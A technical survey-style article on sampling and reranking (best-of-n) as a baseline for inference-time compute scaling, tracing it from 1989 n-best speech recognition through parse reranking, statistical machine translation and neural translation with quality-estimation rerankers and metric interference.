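# Sampling and reranking as a baseline for inference-time compute scaling

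## What sampling and reranking is, and where it came from

Sampling and reranking is a way to get better outputs from a model without changing it. The system produces several outputs for one input, scores each of them and returns the one with the best score. Speech researchers used this method at the end of the 1980s, and researchers in parsing, machine translation and document retrieval later adopted it. In work on large language models, it is usually called *best-of-n*.

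The procedure has three steps. A model called the *generator* produces n *candidates*, each a complete sentence, answer or program. A *reranker* then scores each candidate; it may be a formula, a trained model, a suite of software tests or a second language model acting as judge. Finally, the system selects the highest-scoring candidate. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, write this as y* = arg max v(y), where y ranges over the candidates and v is the scoring function. A working system can consist of little more than these steps. For example, Tan and Monz (2025), in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, name the stages of their translation system sampling, scoring and selection, and draw 512 candidates for each paragraph.

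The candidates may be random samples, which differ because the generator draws each word from a probability distribution. They may instead form an *n-best list*, the n highest-scoring outputs of a systematic search. Beam search, a common choice, builds outputs piece by piece and keeps only the highest-scoring partial outputs at each step.

The *oracle score* is the score a perfect reranker would get by always picking the best available candidate. When answers are either right or wrong, this score is called *coverage*, also written pass@k, and is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The *selection gap* is the difference between the oracle score and the real reranker's score.

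Suppose a model answers every question in a set correctly 30% of the time, and its samples are independent. The chance that ten samples are all wrong is 0.7^10, about 2.8%, so at least one is right about 97% of the time. A perfect reranker would therefore be right 97% of the time, while one that picks at random would be right only 30% of the time, the same as a single sample, despite using ten times the compute to generate answers. A checker that passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers falls between the two. Picking at random from the answers it passes gives a right answer about 80% of the time, a selection gap of 17 points from the perfect reranker. More samples hardly help, because right answers make up only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, of the answers that pass, however many the model generates.

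The 97% depends on every question being equally hard. A model with the same 30% average might be right 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half. Its coverage after ten samples is 50%, and no reranker can score higher than that.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser has to find the most likely sequence of words given the sound, grammar and meaning. Using all this knowledge at once makes the search very large, because grammar and meaning connect words that are far apart. *The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989) proposed applying the knowledge in stages, starting with the sources that rule out the most for the least computation. An acoustic model and a simple statistical grammar first produce a list of the N most likely sentences. Syntax, semantics and larger language models then score only the sentences on that list.

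The standard search of the time, the Viterbi algorithm, keeps only the best path into each state. Chow and Schwartz kept separate records for different word histories, added up the probabilities of paths with the same words, and retained up to N histories per state that scored within a set margin of the best one. Under reasonable constraints, the resulting list is guaranteed to hold the true top N, a guarantee that earlier algorithms lacked. The extra computation grew roughly with the square root of N. Schwartz and Chow (1990) presented the method at the main conference on speech and signal processing in *The N-best algorithms*, the version that later work usually cites.

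Reranking can't help if the right sentence is missing from the list, so Chow and Schwartz measured how often it was there. With a fairly weak statistical grammar, 99% of 215 test sentences had the right answer among the top 24, at an average rank of 1.8. With no grammar, the right answer was missing from a list of 100 about 20% of the time. In a sample list they printed, what the speaker had actually said, "Set chart switch resolution to high", came fifth, below candidates such as "Set charts which resolution to five". The candidates on an n-best list are often nearly identical and can differ by only one word.

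Two years later Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*, used the list to combine two recognisers from different laboratories. The one at BBN, the company where Chow and Schwartz worked, used hidden Markov models, which score speech frame by frame. Boston University's scored each speech sound as a whole, which allowed more acoustic detail but took too much computation for a full search. So the BBN system listed its 20 best sentences and the Boston system rescored them. The sentences were then reordered by a weighted sum of both systems' scores, a grammar score, and counts of words and sounds.

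On a test set from February 1989, the list contained the right sentence 98% of the time. BBN's first choice was right for 71.3% of sentences, and the combined score raised that to 79.3%. More than half of the gain didn't depend on the second recogniser, since rescoring the list with BBN's own model and better-tuned weights gave 75.7%. Boston's model added the other 3.6 points. The selection gap was still close to 19 points.

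On the February 1991 benchmark, the gain almost disappeared. The first choice was right 72.3% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 73.0%, and adding the Boston model did not change that figure but slightly increased word errors. Ostendorf and colleagues had set the weights in advance on the older test set, so the result was no longer inflated by tuning on the test sentences. They had also used a simpler version of the Boston model and a different grammar, which gave only a small gain even on the 1989 sentences. Both results fit the view that a second scorer helps when it is good enough and makes different mistakes from the generator.

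The reranker's own computation also mattered. The Boston model could reuse the boundaries between sounds that BBN's system had found, or search for its own, which took roughly 300 times as much computation. Restricting the search cut that by a factor of 30 with no apparent loss. Finding its own boundaries with the restricted search raised the accuracy of the simpler version of the Boston model from 56.3% to 64.3%.

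### Parsing

A parser turns a sentence into a tree that shows its grammatical structure. Michael Collins introduced reranking models for parse trees in 2000, and Collins and Koo explained the reasons for them five years later in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*. Leading parsers built a tree through a long series of small decisions, each with its own probability, and any new kind of evidence had to fit into that series. Collins and Koo illustrate the difficulty with the simpler task of labelling parts of speech. Almost every sentence contains a verb, but building this fact into a hidden Markov model in the obvious way doubles the number of states, because each state must record whether a verb has appeared yet. A reranker can check for a verb directly because it scores finished analyses.

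Their reranker combined the base parser's probability with about 500,000 other features of the tree. On newspaper text, it raised the F-measure from 88.2% to 89.75%, a 13% reduction in error. The F-measure combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that are found.

Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, developed a faster way to generate the list of candidate parses. Collins had generated his candidates by stopping the parser from discarding inferior analyses of each fragment early, which was slow and yielded only one parse for some sentences. Charniak and Johnson first pruned with a crude grammar and then kept the fifty best analyses of every surviving fragment. Finding fifty parses took only two or three times as long as finding one.

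Their parser's first choice scored 89.7. The oracle score was 91.4 for the top two parses, 94.8 for the top ten, 96.0 for the top 25 and 96.8 for all fifty, so most of the improvement came early in the list. The reranker, with more than a million features, reached 91.0. That was less than a fifth of the gap between the first choice and the fifty-parse oracle, and a perfect choice between the top two parses would have scored higher. The quality of the list also mattered. The same kind of reranker scored 90.4 when trained and tested on Collins's candidates.

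Collins and Koo expected reranking to also work for speech recognition, translation and text generation. Och and colleagues were reranking lists of translations by 2004. Search engines began to fetch documents with a fast method and reorder them with a slower one. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to choose among a language model's answers to school mathematics problems.

### Inference-time compute

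Inference is the use of a model after training. *Inference-time compute* is the computation this takes, and *inference-time compute scaling* means using more of it to get better outputs. "Test-time" means the same as "inference-time" in these phrases. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scaling from methods that update the model during use, because scaling typically leaves no lasting change after the model answers.

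Early examples of scaling inference-time compute came from board games. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could not have beaten top human players without the computation it used during play. Jones (2021) already used the term "test-time compute" in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained many agents to play Hex and found that with ten times more training compute, an agent could play equally well after its compute during play was cut by a similar factor. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reused his data and treated "test-time" and "inference" compute as the same thing.

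The phrase "test-time compute" became common in 2024. In August, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined how a language model should use a fixed amount of compute on a hard question, with best-of-n as the baseline. On 12 September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and reported that its accuracy rose with test-time compute. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2025 AI Index, listed test-time compute among the new reasoning paradigms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaling test-time compute had become widespread across developers by early 2026.

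Much of the evidence in OpenAI's o1 announcement came from sampling and reranking, though the announcement is remembered for longer reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised the score to 83%, and reranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

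A version of OpenAI's model with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant could submit 50 programs per problem. The system generated many more than 50 and chose which to submit using the public tests, tests it had written itself, and a learned score. It earned 213 points, while submitting at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. So the pool contained good programs, and the reranker found only some of them. OpenAI published no numerical values for the compute behind its accuracy curves, so readers cannot tell from its post whether longer reasoning or more samples was the better use of compute.

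Xia and colleagues sort inference-time scaling methods into four families: parallel sampling, tree search, repeated correction of an answer, and long chains of reasoning. Parallel sampling is the most common, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). Tan and Monz use "test-time scaling" and "best-of-n" as names for the same method, which has a long history in translation, where it is called reranking.

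### What a baseline is for

A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat, and it shows how much of a result the new idea accounts for. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses a single sample as its reference, "the bar any test-time method must clear". Beating a single sample shows that extra computation helped, but not whether the particular way of using it did. A system that drafts an answer and revises it nine times calls the model ten times, so comparing it with one call credits the revisions with any improvement that ten calls would have produced anyway. Ten independent samples and a reranker make a more informative control.

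*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) uses repeated sampling as a baseline and compares methods at an equal number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It observes that, outside dedicated audits, comparisons at equal compute appear mostly in papers that propose a new method. The researchers who choose and tune the baseline in those papers therefore have a stake in the new method beating it.

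A control also has to isolate the part of the system being tested. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends giving competing rerankers the same set of candidates, so that any difference in results must come from how they select among them. Only an end-to-end test measures the full system, including the compute used to generate the candidates.

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) shows how easily sampling and iteration can end up being compared under different conditions. On nine tasks, its agents averaged 0.90 when the system kept the best of five attempts, 0.92 after ten rounds of iteration and 0.96 with five hours to iterate. None of these results differed significantly from a single attempt. The iterating agents had also seen documentation that gave the reported score for most tasks, while the best-of-five agents had not.

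Newer methods such as guided search, revision, program evolution and longer reasoning use more computation than a single sample and can improve on it. It is less clear whether they produce better outputs than sampling and reranking on a *matched budget*, where every method may use the same amount of a stated resource. It is also unclear whether anyone should credit them with a gain before making that comparison.

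## Reranking lists of translations in statistical machine translation

Statistical machine translation systems learned from large collections of sentences paired with human translations. In the early 2000s, researchers began to rerank the output of these systems, much as speech researchers had done a decade earlier. Translation researchers first needed a way to measure which candidate was best, because a Chinese sentence has many good English translations, whereas a spoken sentence has one correct transcript.

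### The log-linear model

Early systems multiplied two probabilities. A translation model estimated how well a candidate accounted for the source sentence, and a language model estimated how likely the candidate was as English. Och and Ney (2004), in *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation*, instead used a log-linear model, which can combine any number of scores. It gives a translation e of a source sentence f the probability

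Pr(e | f) = exp(Σ λₘhₘ(e, f)) / Σₑ′ exp(Σ λₘhₘ(e′, f)).

Each hₘ is a *feature*, a number computed from the two sentences, such as the logarithm of the language model's probability or the number of words in the translation. Each λₘ is the weight of that feature. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and pick

ê = arg max Σ λₘhₘ(e, f),

the candidate with the highest weighted sum. Ostendorf and colleagues had combined their speech recognisers with the same kind of sum.

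The choice of translation depends heavily on the weights. Suppose candidate A scores −4 on the translation model and −6 on the language model, while candidate B scores −5 and −4. With both weights at 1, B wins with a total of −9 to A's −10. If the language model's weight falls to 0.2, A wins with −5.2 to B's −5.8.

### BLEU and minimum error rate training

Researchers needed an automatic measure of translation quality to set the weights, and they usually chose BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) tested it against human judgement in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. It counts how many of the output's single words and sequences of two, three and four words also occur in a reference. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it appears in a single reference, so a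 system can't score well by repeating "the".

These counts, added up over the whole test set, give four precisions, p₁ to p₄. BLEU is their geometric mean multiplied by a brevity penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4).

The penalty BP is 1 when the output is at least as long as the references. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the closest references. Researchers usually report BLEU as a percentage.

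Papineni and colleagues had twenty people judge English translations of 50 Chinese sentences by three systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the judgements was 0.99 for the monolingual English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual judges. Both correlations are across the five sets of translations, each scored as a whole, which is easier than telling apart two translations of one sentence.

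Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a way to tune the weights directly on a measure such as BLEU. The usual training method had maximised the probability of the reference translations, which doesn't guarantee the best BLEU score. Direct tuning is awkward because BLEU changes only when a different candidate ranks first, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect but sometimes makes the score jump.

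*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) explains how the method finds these jumps exactly. If only one weight changes, each candidate's total score is a straight line when plotted against that weight. For example, with A and B from before, a third candidate C that scores −8 and −3, and a language model weight of γ, the totals are −4 − 6γ for A, −5 − 4γ for B and −8 − 3γ for C. A has the highest total when γ is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 3, and C when it is above 3. Within each interval the chosen translation stays the same, and so does its quality.

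The procedure finds such crossing points for every sentence in a development set, which is reserved for tuning. It merges them into one sequence, computes the score of the whole set in each interval between them, and moves the weight to the interval with the best score. The same calculation works when several weights move together along a line. Because the new weights may favour translations that were not on the original lists, the system translates the development set again and adds any new candidates to the lists. The process repeats until no new candidates appear and the weights stop changing.

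### Why researchers reranked lists

A decoder, the part of the system that searches for a translation, builds its output piece by piece. Och and Ney's decoder used dynamic programming, which saves work by merging partial translations when their differences cannot affect how later words are scored. Features that link distant words prevent many of these mergers, a problem Collins and Koo had described in parsing.

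Adding a feature to a reranker only requires computing one more number for each complete translation in a list. Och, Gildea and colleagues chose reranking for this reason in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), as they regarded efficient search with long-range dependencies as a research topic in itself. Their decoder had to run only once, and a team of thirteen could then try hundreds of features on the same lists. However, reranking could only select translations that were already on the list.

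### How good the lists were

Och and colleagues worked on Chinese-to-English translation, with a baseline system trained on about 170 million English words. The system produced 16,384 candidates for each sentence. They tuned the weights on 993 sentences and tested on 878 others, each with four human reference translations. The baseline's first choices scored 31.6 BLEU on the test set.

Before adding features, they measured how much a perfect reranker could gain. For each list length, they searched for the set of candidates with the highest BLEU score. This oracle score rose from 31.6 with one candidate to 37.3 with 16 and 45.3 with 1,024.

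The oracle overstates the list's quality because it uses the same four references to choose candidates and to score them. Among a thousand translations, some will happen to share the references' wording without being better, and the oracle selects these. Och and colleagues could see the distortion by scoring human translations in the same way. Measured against three references, the human translations scored 35.8, while the oracle for 1,024 candidates scored 40.0.

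They therefore computed a stricter oracle, using one reference to choose the candidates and the other three to score them, and averaged the results over all four choices of reference. The table shows both kinds of oracle from Och and colleagues. BLEU tends to be higher with more references, so only the last two columns are comparable with the human score of 35.8.

| Candidates per sentence | Same four references choose and score | Same three references choose and score | One reference chooses, the other three score |
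|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 64 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| 256 | 42.8 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,096 | 47.3 | 41.8 | 32.0 |

On the three-reference scale, 1,024 candidates appeared to offer a gain of 11.7 points. Holding out the scoring references reduced the gain to 3.4 points, which left the oracle well below the human translators. The stricter figure is probably too low, because a single reference is a poor basis for judging translations that are equally good but worded differently, and a bilingual reader would choose better. The real room for improvement was therefore probably between the two figures.

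### Which features helped

The team reranked the top 1,000 candidates using a combination of features and reached 32.9, a gain of 1.3 points. That is less than a tenth of the four-reference oracle's gain, but more than a third of the stricter oracle's 3.4-point gain. The second comparison is rough because the two gains were measured with different numbers of references.

Most of the improvement came from one simple feature based on IBM Model 1, a translation model from the early 1990s that ignores word order. Adding this feature alone raised the score to 32.5. For each Chinese word, the model adds up the probabilities of that word being a translation of each English word in the candidate, then multiplies the sums for all the Chinese words. If the candidate leaves out an important word, nothing in the English accounts for the corresponding Chinese word, so its sum is tiny and lowers the whole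 product.

The baseline system tended to drop such words, and Model 1 corrected this weakness. Running the model in the other direction, from Chinese to English, brought no gain. Och and colleagues suspected that the reversed model overlapped with a feature the baseline already had.

Two features describing how neighbouring phrases were reordered scored 32.0 and 31.9. The 95% confidence interval was about 0.8 points, so neither gain was distinguishable from chance. The same was true of every feature based on grammar, which was disappointing because better grammar had been a main aim of the project.

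The most obvious grammatical feature, the probability that a statistical parser assigned to a translation, seemed to make the results significantly worse. A fluent sentence should be easier to parse than a garbled one, but Och and colleagues found that the parser's average log-probabilities were −147.2 for the system's first choices, −148.5 for the oracle translations and −154.9 for the human references. A higher number means a more probable sentence, so the parser ranked the three groups in the reverse order of quality.

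This is partly because a parser's probability also depends on the words. Human translators used more rare and unfamiliar words than the machine did, and such words make a sentence less probable whatever its grammar. Dividing by the probability of the individual words should have removed some of this effect, but the corrected feature didn't help either.

The grammatical tools also hid errors they were supposed to reveal. Given "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", the part-of-speech tagger labelled "achievements" as a verb because a verb was likely in that position. A feature that checked for a verb would then have passed the sentence, even though it has none. Developers had trained these tools on well-edited newspaper text, where almost every sentence is grammatical.

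More elaborate models compared the English parse tree with the Chinese sentence. One of them ran for about five days on ten processors and covered less than 30% of the lists, even though the team started with the shortest sentences. On the development sentences it processed, it scored the oracle translation above the system's first choice 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It raised BLEU to only 31.7. Cutting the trees into small fragments made the method fast enough to cover 98% of the lists and raised BLEU to 32.0, the best result for any single syntactic feature.

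Och and colleagues suggested several reasons why syntax failed. The parsers were trained on about a hundredth as much data as the translation system. BLEU might not reflect better grammar, in which case tuning on BLEU would also set the weights badly. A list of 1,000 translations might contain too few grammatical alternatives. The tuning method also seemed to overfit when there were many features, fitting chance patterns in the development set.

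### Changing how the reranker learns

If tuning was the weak point, a different training method might get more out of the same features. Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) tested this on the same lists in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*. They started from methods that learn to separate the best candidate from all the others. These had worked for parsing, where each sentence had one correct tree and an average of 27 candidates. In translation, each sentence had about 1,000 candidates and several references, so two candidates could each be close to a different reference. Labeling one right and the other wrong would train the reranker to separate translations that were both good.

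Their *splitting* algorithm instead learned to separate a group of good translations at the top of each list from a group of bad ones at the bottom, ignoring those in the middle. A second algorithm, *ordinal regression*, learned from pairs of candidates at least 20 places apart in which one rank number was at most half the other. It gave a pair at ranks p and q a weight of 1/p − 1/q, so confusing 1st place with 30th counted for 0.97, while confusing 300th with 600th counted for less than 0.002. This weighting suited a reranker because it returns only its top choice, so the order of bad translations doesn't matter.

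The new algorithms scored almost the same as minimum error rate training. With Model 1 and three other added features, minimum error rate training scored 32.6, splitting 32.8 and ordinal regression 32.7. With larger combinations of features, the scores were 32.9, 32.6 and 32.9. None of these differences was significant. When Shen and colleagues added 50 features, most of them individually weak, splitting converged very slowly and ordinal regression had not converged after 10,000 rounds.

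Even the gain over the baseline may be slightly too high. Shen and colleagues report that the project had generated 450 features and evaluated each one on the test data, and they used those scores to choose the features for their larger sets. When a team tries hundreds of features on 878 sentences, some will look useful by luck, and a fresh test set would have removed that advantage.

### How long a list is useful

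Another possible remedy was a longer list. *Are Very Large N-best Lists Useful for SMT?* (Hasan, Zens and Ney, 2007) used up to 100,000 different translations per sentence, again from Chinese to English. The decoder stored its alternatives in a *word graph*, a network in which each path from start to end spells out a translation. A shortest-path algorithm could list the best translations quickly. Many paths gave the same sentence divided into phrases in different ways, so the program generated an average of 7.4 million paths per sentence and removed the duplicates.

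On the development set, the first choices scored 36.1 BLEU. Hasan and colleagues estimated the oracle score by picking the candidate that needed the fewest word changes to match a reference. The oracle score was 38.8 with ten candidates, 41.3 with 100, 43.3 with 1,000, 44.4 with 10,000 and 45.3 with 100,000. They described this growth as roughly linear in the logarithm of the list's length, but each tenfold increase added less than the one before, falling from 2.7 points for the first to 0.9 for the last.

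The actual reranker combined the decoder's score with Model 1, language models trained on up to 2.5 billion words, and other features. With 10,000 candidates it reached 37.7 on the development set, a gain of 1.6 points. Increasing the number of candidates to 60,000, the most that fit in memory during tuning, added another 0.1 points. On the test set, the gain was only about half a point over a baseline of 31.5.

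Hasan and colleagues then ran a short check to test the reranking models separately from the quality of the candidate list. They added the human reference translations to the candidates and scored everything with the models. Fewer than a quarter of the references ranked first, so in most cases the models would not have selected a human translation even if the decoder had found it. This result matches the parser's low scores for human sentences and explains why extra candidates helped so little.

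More candidates could still help in tuning. Macherey and colleagues adapted minimum error rate training to use every translation in a word graph, which contains several orders of magnitude more translations than an n-best list. Tuning became much faster, but BLEU improved only moderately.

### The selection gap around 2010

At the end of the decade, the best candidate was still usually far from the top of the list. Srivastava, Ma and Way (2011), in *Oracle-based Training for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation*, examined French-to-English translation with 2,000 test sentences. In lists of 1,000, the candidate closest to the reference ranked first for only 16.2% of sentences and 11th or lower for more than three-quarters. The system scored 32.47 BLEU and the oracle 37.50.

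One of their examples shows that such a gap is partly real. The French sentence is "N'y a-t-il pas ici deux poids, deux mesures?", and the reference is "Is this not a case of double standards?" The system's first choice, "is there not here two weights, two measures?", translates the idiom word for word. Further down the list was "is there not a case of double standards here?", which is clearly better. But sentence-level BLEU gave exactly the same score to "is there not here a case of double standards?", despite its clumsier word order. The list also contained about 20 copies of the first choice before the next different sentence, so it was less varied than its length suggests.

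Srivastava and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing only the weights. They shifted each weight by the difference between its feature's average value in the oracle translations and in the first choices. This raised the share of sentences with the oracle translation in the top five from 19.65% to 21.85%. But the oracle translation came first slightly less often, and BLEU fell from 32.47 to 31.84.

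Along with Shen's results, this suggested that the features held too little information about which translation was better, and that new weights or training methods could not make up for this. However, according to *Re-Ranking*, a bibliography page on statistical translation, Duh and Kirchhoff improved on the log-linear model in 2008 without adding features. They used boosting, which combines several weak scorers into a stronger one. The log-linear model's weighted sum had therefore missed some of the information in the existing features. Other systems kept the scores and changed the decision rule, for example with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which favours the candidate most similar to the others.

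## Sampling and quality estimation in neural machine translation

In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced statistical systems as the standard technology for machine translation. A neural translation model writes its output from left to right, one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the source sentence x and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over the tokens:

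log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x).

Most systems used beam search to look for the translation with the highest total log-probability. The obvious way to use more computation was to widen the beam, keeping more partial translations at each step, but beyond a certain width this made the translations worse.

### The most probable translation

In statistical systems, a wider beam usually improved the output, though by less and less. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems from Edinburgh on eight language pairs and found that in almost every case quality fell once the beam passed a certain size. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each candidate's log-probability by its length moved the best size to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but even wider beams lowered quality.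 Quality fell mainly because wider beams found shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its name.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable translation. Their program first ran beam search and recorded the log-probability of its result. It then searched the other possible translations, abandoning each partial translation as soon as its log-probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because each added token lowers the log-probability.

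On 2,169 sentences translated from English to German, beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3 BLEU, while exact search, which finds the model's most probable translation, scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced usable output because it missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time.

An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose the model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7, because other wordings are also acceptable. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation is more probable, even though random sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand samples.

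Correcting for length didn't solve the problem. On about half of the test set, exact search with length-normalised scores reached 36.4 BLEU, while ordinary beam search reached 37.0. A larger and better-tuned model still assigned the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. The generator's probability was therefore a poor guide for extra computation, and researchers needed another score to choose between candidates.

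### Sampling candidates

Reranking requires varied candidates. Beam search tends to return nearly identical translations, whereas random sampling covers more of the possible ones. Two settings control how random the samples are.

*Temperature* changes how strongly the generator favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

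*Nucleus sampling* removes unlikely tokens altogether. It samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p = 0.8, the system in the example would keep the first two tokens and choose the first two-thirds of the time. The set may range from one or two tokens when the probability is concentrated to hundreds when it is spread out.

Even a small chance of sampling a bad token at each step adds up over a whole translation. If bad tokens together have a 2% chance at each step, 45% of 30-token translations will contain at least one. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that neural models generally spread probability too widely over the possible translations, which makes translations sampled directly from them poor.

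Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared these ways of generating candidates. With plain sampling, even the reranked output usually scored well below ordinary beam search. This was partly due to label smoothing, a training technique that moves some probability from the correct token to all the others. When they trained a model without label smoothing, plain sampling improved greatly but still did worse than nucleus sampling or beam search with a normally trained model.

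### Noisy-channel reranking

One way to get an outside score was to add two more neural networks. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) gives the combined score as

score(y) = log P(y | x) + λ₁ log P(x | y) + λ₂ log P(y).

P(y | x) comes from the ordinary translation model. P(x | y) comes from a *channel model*, which translates in the opposite direction and measures how well the candidate predicts the source sentence. P(y) comes from a language model and measures how natural the candidate is. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are set on validation data.

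The name comes from an old view of translation that treats the source sentence as a garbled version of a message in the target language. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), and P(x) is the same for every candidate. So if all three models were perfect, adding the two extra terms with equal weights would not change the ranking. The extra terms help because real models make different mistakes, and because a language model can learn from untranslated text.

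A translation model can make too little use of the source when the words it has already generated strongly predict the next one. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as the input being "explained away". A channel model corrects this by penalising translations that omit source content, as IBM Model 1 did for Och's team in 2004.

*Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Li and Jurafsky, 2016) had already reranked neural translations with these three scores and a length term, with weights set by minimum error rate training. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee et al., 2019) tested the method with candidate lists of different lengths. On German-to-English news, increasing the list from 5 candidates to 100 added 2.4 BLEU with the noisy-channel score. The next-largest gain was 1.4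 BLEU, from a combination that used a right-to-left translation model instead of the channel model. With the longest lists, noisy-channel reranking beat the translation model alone by up to 4.0 BLEU. Additional candidates now helped because the translation was no longer chosen by the generator's probability alone.

*Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng et al., 2019) describes a system that used noisy-channel reranking at WMT, an annual conference where teams compete to translate the same texts. Human judges ranked the system first in all four language directions the team entered. The team also filtered its training data, added machine-translated text and combined several models, so the ranking doesn't show how much reranking contributed. Facebook's teams kept the method for the next two years, and in 2021 they set the reranking weights by trying 1,000 random combinations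 (*Facebook AI WMT21 News Translation Task Submission*, 2021).

### Trained rerankers and quality estimation

The noisy-channel models were trained to predict text, not to tell good translations from bad ones. *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Auli and Ranzato, 2021) trains a large network to make this distinction. The network takes the source sentence and a candidate translation as input and returns a score.

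Deguchi, Imamura and colleagues trained such a reranker in *NAIST-NICT WMT'23 General MT Task Submission* (2023). A translation model generated 50 candidates for each of 28 million sentences. The team scored each candidate with BLEU against the human translation, rescaled the scores for each sentence's candidates to between 0 and 1, and converted them into probabilities that favoured the better candidates. They then trained the reranker to reproduce those probabilities. Because every candidate gets some probability, training doesn't have to label one of two good translations as wrong, a problem Shen and colleagues had encountered in 2004.

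Lee's reranker improved on beam search by up to 4 BLEU across four language directions, and combining it with noisy-channel reranking helped further. But it still learned to predict BLEU, which undervalues correct translations that use different words from the reference.

*Quality estimation* (QE) models instead predict how a human would rate a translation, without using a reference translation. They grew out of learned metrics such as COMET, a pretrained multilingual network trained further to predict human ratings from the source, the candidate and a reference. COMET-QE is a version that needs no reference, so a system can use it as what language model research calls a reward model, to choose between translations of new sentences.

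These metrics matched human judgement better than BLEU did, but researchers had tested this mostly on the output of ordinary systems. A reranker picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of candidates, so it may choose translations that the metric overrates.

### When a metric chooses the translation

Fernandes and colleagues tested this risk with human judges. They used two strong models from Facebook's 2019 entry, one for English to German and one for English to Russian, and trained two small models on about 200,000 sentence pairs each. The baseline was beam search with a beam size of five. The rerankers chose from up to 200 candidates, generated by nucleus sampling for the strong models and beam search for the small ones.

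The simplest reranker returned the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score. A tuned reranker used a weighted sum of four QE models' scores and the generator's log-probability. Minimum error rate training chose the weights that maximised COMET on validation sentences with reference translations. A third system used the tuned reranker to shorten the list, then applied minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

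Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5. For the strong models, experts also marked every error, with a penalty of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. The table gives Fernandes and colleagues' results for English to Russian, where higher is better in every column.

| How the system chose | COMET | Human rating | Expert error-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.8 |
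| COMET-QE alone | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.3 |
| Tuned reranker | 0.644 | 3.65 | 86.0 |
| Tuned reranker, then MBR | 0.674 | 3.72 | 86.8 |
| Human reference | – | 4.07 | 99.3 |

Reranking by COMET-QE alone raised COMET sharply but made the translations worse, with critical errors rising from 49 to 80. The same reranker raised COMET on all four datasets but did not raise the human rating on any of them. COMET and COMET-QE are similar models, so they probably overrate the same translations.

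This problem is called *metric interference*. A metric overstates a system's quality when the system has used that metric, or a related one, to choose its output. Och and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem when they used the same references to pick the oracle translations and to score them.

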